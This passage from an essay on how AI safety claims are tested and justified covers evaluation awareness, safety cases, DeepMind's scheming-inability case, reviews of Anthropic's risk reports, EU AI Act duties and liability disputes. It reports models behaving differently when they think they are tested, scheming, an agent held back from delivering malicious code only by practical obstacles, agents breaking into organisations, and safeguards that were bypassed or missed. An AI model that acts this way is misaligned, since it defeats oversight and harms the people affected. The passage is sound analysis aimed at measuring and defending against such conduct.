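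A model's beliefs about its situation can also make it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It was right, and it might have been more careful with real people. But testers can't dismiss bad behaviour just because a model said it was in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said that a real maintainer was simulated.

A developer can look for a model's belief that it is being tested both inside the model and in what it writes. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2 and found that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.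 Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the belief's effect.

Testers can instead try to make their tests harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built scenarios that models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Building such scenarios will get harder as models improve at spotting small inconsistencies, and the whole internet is much harder to simulate convincingly than an office.

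Of the seven conditions, the model's belief about whether it is being tested is therefore the hardest for testers to match. Butler and Finelli did not face this problem, because flight software has no such belief.

Two sets of tests can rank the same model as better but differ greatly in how much better they show it to be. In a separate Anthropic assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The rate fell by a factor of less than three in that assessment, but by a factor of 200 in AISI's scenarios, from 60% to 0.3%. The tests used different scenarios and counted different things as failures, so neither 30% nor 0.3% is Mythos 5.1's overall failure rate.

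### A defined way to fail

Somebody has to decide what to count before doing any of this arithmetic. David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, argues that people who call language models safe have usually skipped this step. Engineers verify a metal rod against a standard it could fail to meet, such as carrying a certain load at a certain temperature for a certain time. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, check for many known problems but have no such standard. Manheim concludes that without one, a model isn't "partly safe" or "good enough for consumer use", and that a company that releases it without saying what it is safe for has released an unsafe model.

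One reader objected to the last step, arguing that a rod that meets a safety standard for some part of a car would make the car exactly as safe if nobody had written the standard. Using the rod without a standard would be foolish, but that is a fact about the people who use it, not about the rod. The reader added that meeting a standard shows little unless the standard is reasonable, and that nobody can fully define "reasonable" without eventually relying on common sense.

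The objection is a good reason not to call every untested model unsafe, because a model may be harmless even if nobody is justified in saying so. But it doesn't refute Manheim's main point, which, as he said in reply, was about people's claims and their confidence in them. If a company announces that its model is safe but can't say what would count as a failure, no test result could show that the claim is wrong, so no test result can support it either.

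AISI's 100 scenarios show how much a test result depends on the definition of failure. AISI divided an attack into stages, from investigating an outsider to delivering malicious code. All eight models often investigated outsiders, but only six ever tried to deliver anything. GPT-5.5 never did in 500 runs, so it passes if only delivery counts as failure. But the main reason it gave for holding back was that something practical stood in the way, not that the attack would be wrong. It might attempt delivery if a company gave it better tools, and the company would get no warning of this from a specification that counted only deliveries.

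### Proving a failure rate

Once developers have defined failure, they can try to combine proof with statistics. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose this for robots, driverless cars and other AI systems with bodies. They think proving that such a system will never fail is impractical, because the world contains too many situations and the AI models are too complicated. They also distrust ordinary simulated testing, because simulators differ from the real world and can make a system look safer than it is.

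They want developers to prove something weaker, that the system's residual risk is below a threshold θ. Let *x* be a scenario, such as one car journey, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it doesn't. The residual risk is the average of *f*(*x*) over all scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs in real use. After proving that the risk is below θ, developers would have to keep improving the system and lowering θ. Society already accepts thresholds of this kind. He and colleagues cite one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft and one in 10,000 items for robots that handle goods.

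A proof can greatly reduce the testing needed for such a claim. Suppose engineers prove that a delivery robot can hit somebody only when its camera is blocked, and records show that the camera is blocked on one trip in 1,000. They then test only trips with a blocked camera. If the robot hits nobody in 3,000 of these trips, the failure rate on such trips is below one in 1,000, so the rate over all trips is below one in a million. Without the proof, they would have needed three million trips in which the robot hit nobody.

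The hard part is getting from a simulator to the world. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probability that the simulator gives to any group of scenarios and that group's real probability. Since *f*(*x*) is always 0 or 1:

> real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + *d*

After 30 million clean simulated trips, the simulated rate is below one in ten million. But if the engineers can only show that *d* is at most one in 1,000, their upper bound on the real rate is also about one in 1,000, and a billion more simulated trips would barely change it. The grid controller had the same problem, since even a much stronger proof hardly reduced the risk that its world model was wrong.

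He and colleagues also distinguish between surroundings that react to the system and those that don't. Engineers can estimate how often it rains from weather records, because the car doesn't affect the rain. But people may change their behaviour in response to the car, and some may try to make it fail. For people, He and colleagues recommend assuming the worst behaviour that is reasonable, given the law and what experts know.

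This may work for a car, because physics limits what other drivers can do. But an email assistant may receive anything that anyone can write, so nobody can list the worst cases. An average over past messages is also little help in predicting how the assistant will handle a message that an attacker has designed to be different from all of them. He and his colleagues exclude malware and web attacks from their proposal. For the assistant, engineers would use statistics for ordinary mistakes but would need another way to deal with attacks, such as a design like CaMeL that limits what a successful attack can do.

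## Safety cases, the law and naming what is declared safe

A company may have tested an AI system, watched people use it and proved something about part of it, but it still has to decide whether this evidence is enough. In several older industries, engineers write out the reasoning behind such decisions in a safety case. British nuclear engineers began doing so in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and carmakers and hospitals have since followed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

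### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes the usual parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false. *Evidence* is something people can inspect, such as test results or a proof. An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. All of this applies only in a stated *context*. For the pharmacy's ordering tool, a very small safety case might look like this:

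- **Context:** one pharmacy, where all the patients are adults.
- **Claim:** the tool will not send an order for a dangerous dose.
- **Evidence:** a proof that the dose check never approves more than 500 milligrams, and a diagram of how orders reach the dispatch queue.
- **Argument:** every order goes through the check, and 500 milligrams is safe for any adult.

Writers of safety cases tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for this. In the template, the claim that an AI poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack is followed directly by evidence, with no explanation of how the evidence supports it. If the pharmacy went straight from the proof to the claim, a reader might not notice that the claim depends on the patients being adults.

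Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI developers write safety cases too late. Aerospace engineers start theirs during design and keep them up to date until the system is retired. Developers of advanced AI mostly write theirs to justify releasing a finished product, on the grounds that testers found nothing seriously wrong. But an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. The complaint resembles Russell's, since a safety case can also come too late to affect the system it describes. AI developers can only partly follow this advice, because they often can't say which training decisions make a model behave well, but they can record why they filtered certain data or withheld certain permissions.

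### Three arguments and what would void them

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that developers could make about the worst harms. Three of them now appear in most safety cases for advanced AI:

| Argument | What it concerns | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is incapable of the harm | The model, in any system people might build with it | A more capable model, further training, or tools and documents that supply the missing ability |
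| Safeguards prevent the harm | One system | A gap in a filter, a new permission, theft of the model's parameters, or a model that can get around the safeguards |
| The model can be trusted not to do it | The model, in every context it will meet | Further training, unfamiliar contexts, or signs that it behaved well only because it recognised the tests |

An argument from incapability covers the most contexts, so testers have to give the model the best tools a user might attach. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked knowledge of biological threats but could use such information when it was provided in context.

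In *A Structured Approach*, an argument from safeguards assumes that the model could cause serious harm but the system restricts it, that nobody will lift the restrictions, and that nobody will steal the model's parameters. The last two assumptions are about the company's future conduct and security, so the argument can fail without any change to the product. It can also fail unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, Anthropic discovered a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months, and then raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

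People can easily confuse incapability with trust. *A Structured Approach* includes a sample argument that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used" because training makes it refuse. But a model that refuses to explain something may still know it. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, a little training on school maths undid many refusals. A developer who treats trained refusal as incapability will watch for stronger models but not for retraining.

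### What DeepMind's safety case was about

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a scheming AI would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled person, and used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both.

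*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the safety case but couldn't tell what it covered. The "AI model" in its claim could have meant the language model alone, or the model together with a scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. Which of these it meant could change the conclusion. For example, a model that forgets everything between conversations would struggle to carry out a plan lasting several weeks, but it could leave itself notes if it had long-term memory.

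The context was unclear too. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Search and Gmail. It also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident causing over $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also wanted to know what would show that the case was no longer valid. Developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that, according to the case, the model lacks, because an assistant that understands its situation is more useful.

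The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires much stealth. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, one bad change got through ordinary checks. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, but the damage from CrowdStrike's update exceeded it in Britain alone. These were accidents, and someone doing the same thing deliberately might need some stealth to get the change approved, but the CrowdStrike case makes it hard to believe that this would always take exceptional skill.

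Barrett and colleagues concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked strong stealth abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in deployment. They judged the document as if DeepMind had used it to decide on a release, though DeepMind may have meant it only as research. Barrett and colleagues also say the document's gaps are typical of the field.

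### When risk is low because the model is weak

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines all three arguments. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It rates the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in the previous report.

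In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates leading AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training reassured them much less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version they read, but missing from the public one, led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact any of it.

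A verdict of this kind offers little comfort about the next model. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, is inclined to, and gets past the safeguards. Suppose also that a reviewer gives these conditions probabilities of 1%, 20% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold:

> 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises fiftyfold to 5%. The true increase could be larger, since a more capable model would probably also be better at getting past safeguards. If the safeguards were instead the main protection and failed only once in 1,000 times, even against the stronger model, the risk from that model would be about 0.05%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reader needs to know what a verdict of "low" depends on.

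An argument from incapability extends to weaker models. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's February 2026 report made a claim about "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model", though METR thought the report did not adequately support it. Such a claim requires ranking models by capability, which is not always possible. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model, which it used only internally, was stronger than Mythos 5 in some areas and weaker in others, so a verdict about one did not automatically apply to the other.

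A safety verdict may also go out of date quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that speed, a margin of safety that would have lasted a year at the earlier rate would last about six months. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

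The August report describes Anthropic's models as they were on 15 July, so the October review assessed a situation three months old. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR (2026) now considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than an assessment of one model when it goes on sale. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and an assessment tied to the release date would miss that period.

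### When somebody else changes the model

Anthropic decides when to change its own models, but most companies that build AI products rent a model from another company, which may update it without telling them. *A Structured Approach* says that such updates undermine the basic assumption in traditional safety cases that engineers can freeze a system once they have approved it.

The paper works through the example of a government office that normally has two people score each bid for a contract. In a pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them, with the bid, the policies and the scoring rules in its prompt. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the office claimed only that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 invented bids, pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a person paired with GPT-4o 2.8% of the time. The office had set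 a limit of 5%.

If these percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the difference is less than half a bid, which is too small to show that the AI improved the process. The office claimed only that the process was no worse, which is easier to support. But two reviewers can agree on a bad decision, so consistent decisions aren't necessarily accurate.

The 2.8% figure also describes only the version of GPT-4o that the office tested, so it goes out of date if OpenAI changes the model, even if the office changes nothing. The paper therefore recommends a new claim after every update, that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The office would support this claim with a formal procedure for making or reversing changes, a comparison with the previous version, ongoing measurements that stay within preset limits, and a record of who approved the update.

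Comparing each version only with the previous one is risky. If every update raised the rate of inconsistency by half a percentage point, which is too little to detect with 200 bids, each update would pass. But after five updates the rate would be 5.3%, above the office's limit. The office should also compare each version with the original and with the fixed limit.

None of this helps if the office doesn't know the model has changed. A contract can require the supplier to keep a version available and announce its replacement. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains a more developed arrangement that the US Food and Drug Administration has for medical software, in which the manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will keep the software safe and effective while making them. An office without such promises could rescore the same few bids every week and look for sudden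 differences, though this would catch only changes that affect those bids' scores.

### Who answers for the model and who for the system

The European Union's AI Act gives different duties to companies that supply models and companies that build systems on them. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the market must document it and give the companies that build on it the information they need. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce that risk. A company that provides a high-risk system, such as an AI tutor that grades school pupils, has separate duties concerning risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

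Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. For models, the European Commission's guidelines suggest that a modification may create a new model if it uses a third as much computing power as the original training. Sun and colleagues doubt that computing power is the right measure, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's guardrails. A firm that did this would fall far below the threshold, even though nobody could still rely on the original safety tests. The firm would still be responsible for its product if that product were a high-risk system, but otherwise it would have few duties for either the model or the system.

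The Act's distinction between models and systems is also less clear than it seems. A code of practice for model providers lists filters and gradual release among the ways to reduce a model's risks, so a provider can meet a duty about its model partly through measures applied to the system. These measures protect users of the provider's own service, but may not protect people affected by a downloaded copy of the model.

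Companies that sign the code also have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including its system prompt. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), they must renew the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and report within five days of a confirmed update.

The duties for models came first. They have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The Act originally set the duties for most high-risk systems to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Postponement would prolong the period in which the firms that know most about how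 people use a product have fewer duties than the firms that supply the model.

### Three disputes about where the fault lay

Courts and regulators have already had to decide which part of an AI product was at fault. When a Shanghai court convicted AlienChat's two developers in September 2025, it had to decide whether the app or the licensed model behind it was responsible. The developers argued that any large language model can write obscene material and that their app only gave people access to one. The prosecutors asked why this app produced so much of it, and the court attributed the output to the developers' own prompts and safety settings. The developers appealed.

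The developers were right that their app needed a model capable of writing the material. But the same model could have powered a tutor that never wrote it, and the developers chose the settings that determined whether it did. Under the decision, the fault lies with whoever controlled those settings. The decision would be harder to defend if the app had used the supplier's default settings and the model had still written obscene stories for people who asked for homework help.

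In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after adding notices and ways for people to exercise their rights. OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed any personal data from the model. The authority later fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

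The order applied to the service, but part of the complaint was about how OpenAI had made the model. Adding a notice to a website does not remove anything from a model's parameters. OpenAI provided both the service and the model, so the authority could at least deal with one company. If a small firm had run the chatbot on a rented model, it could have added the notices but could not have retrained the model.

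The third dispute was about Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that collected photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them. By 2024 it had a database of more than 50 billion face images, which it converted into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. Clearview argued that its recognition algorithm was neutral and separate from the database. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union restricted access to the database, including for most private organisations in the United States, but still allowed the company to sell the algorithm by itself. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia objected to the whole process, from collecting the photographs to matching the faces.

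Sun and colleagues' definitions class the algorithm as a model and the database as another part of the system, so the American settlement followed a real technical boundary. The settlement was reasonable if the main danger was that a stranger could identify anyone from a photograph, because an algorithm with no database can't do that. It was a poor answer to people who objected to Clearview training on their photographs, because the algorithm had also learned from scraped photographs. A regulator therefore has to identify the harm before it can tell whether restricting one component is enough.

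### From "this model is safe" to a claim people can check

Suppose that the supplier of the pharmacy's language model says, "This model is safe." The pharmacy can't test that sentence, because it leaves out everything that DeepMind's reviewers had to ask about. The pharmacy could replace it with a claim about its own ordering tool:

| What to name | The pharmacy's claim |
|---|---|
| Version | The supplier's model of 14 September 2026, with no further training |
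| Configuration | System prompt 12; the model can read records and draft orders, but only a pharmacist can send them |
| Context | One pharmacy with trained staff, adult patients and about 200 orders a day |
| Harm | Poisoning by an overdose, counted as any order above the patient's safe dose that reaches the dispatch queue |
| Threshold | Fewer than one such order in 10,000 |
| Evidence | The model drafted no overdoses in 3,000 past orders, and pharmacists caught all 30 overdoses that testers planted |
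| Expiry | Ninety days after the tests, or as soon as anything in the first three rows changes |

The evidence supports the threshold. By the rule of three, the model drafts an overdose in fewer than one order in 1,000, and pharmacists miss fewer than one overdose in ten. Multiplying these limits gives fewer than one missed overdose in 10,000 orders. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so the pharmacy can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

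The second step works only if the planted overdoses resemble the model's real mistakes. The pharmacists also mustn't know which orders are tests, for much the same reason that testers don't want a model to know when it is being tested. Even then, pharmacists who see the tool get hundreds of orders right may begin to approve its drafts without reading them. This is one reason for the claim to expire after ninety days even if nobody changes the software.

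The pharmacy will send about 18,000 orders in ninety days, so the claim allows for up to 1.8 overdoses. The owner may find this unacceptable, or she may learn that the pharmacists made more mistakes than that without the tool. She would not have known there was a choice to make if she had been told only that the tool was "safe". If she wants a stricter threshold, she can collect more evidence or add the 500-milligram dose check, which the calculation does not include.

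Somebody also has to check that the actual configuration and context match the claim. They did not match in the hacking exercises where Claude agents broke into real organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. It later searched about 481 million transcripts. The pharmacy can run a much simpler check by trying each morning to send an order without a pharmacist's approval.

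The supplier can make a useful claim of its own by filling in the same table. It doesn't know about this pharmacy, so under "context" it would list conditions for customers to meet, such as having a pharmacist approve every order. If the pharmacy meets those conditions, it could then use the supplier's tests as evidence.

If the supplier replaces the model on day 40, the pharmacy's claim expires that day. The pharmacists go back to writing orders themselves while somebody runs the 3,000 past orders through the new version. If the new model makes different kinds of mistakes, the testers also have to plant 30 new overdoses.
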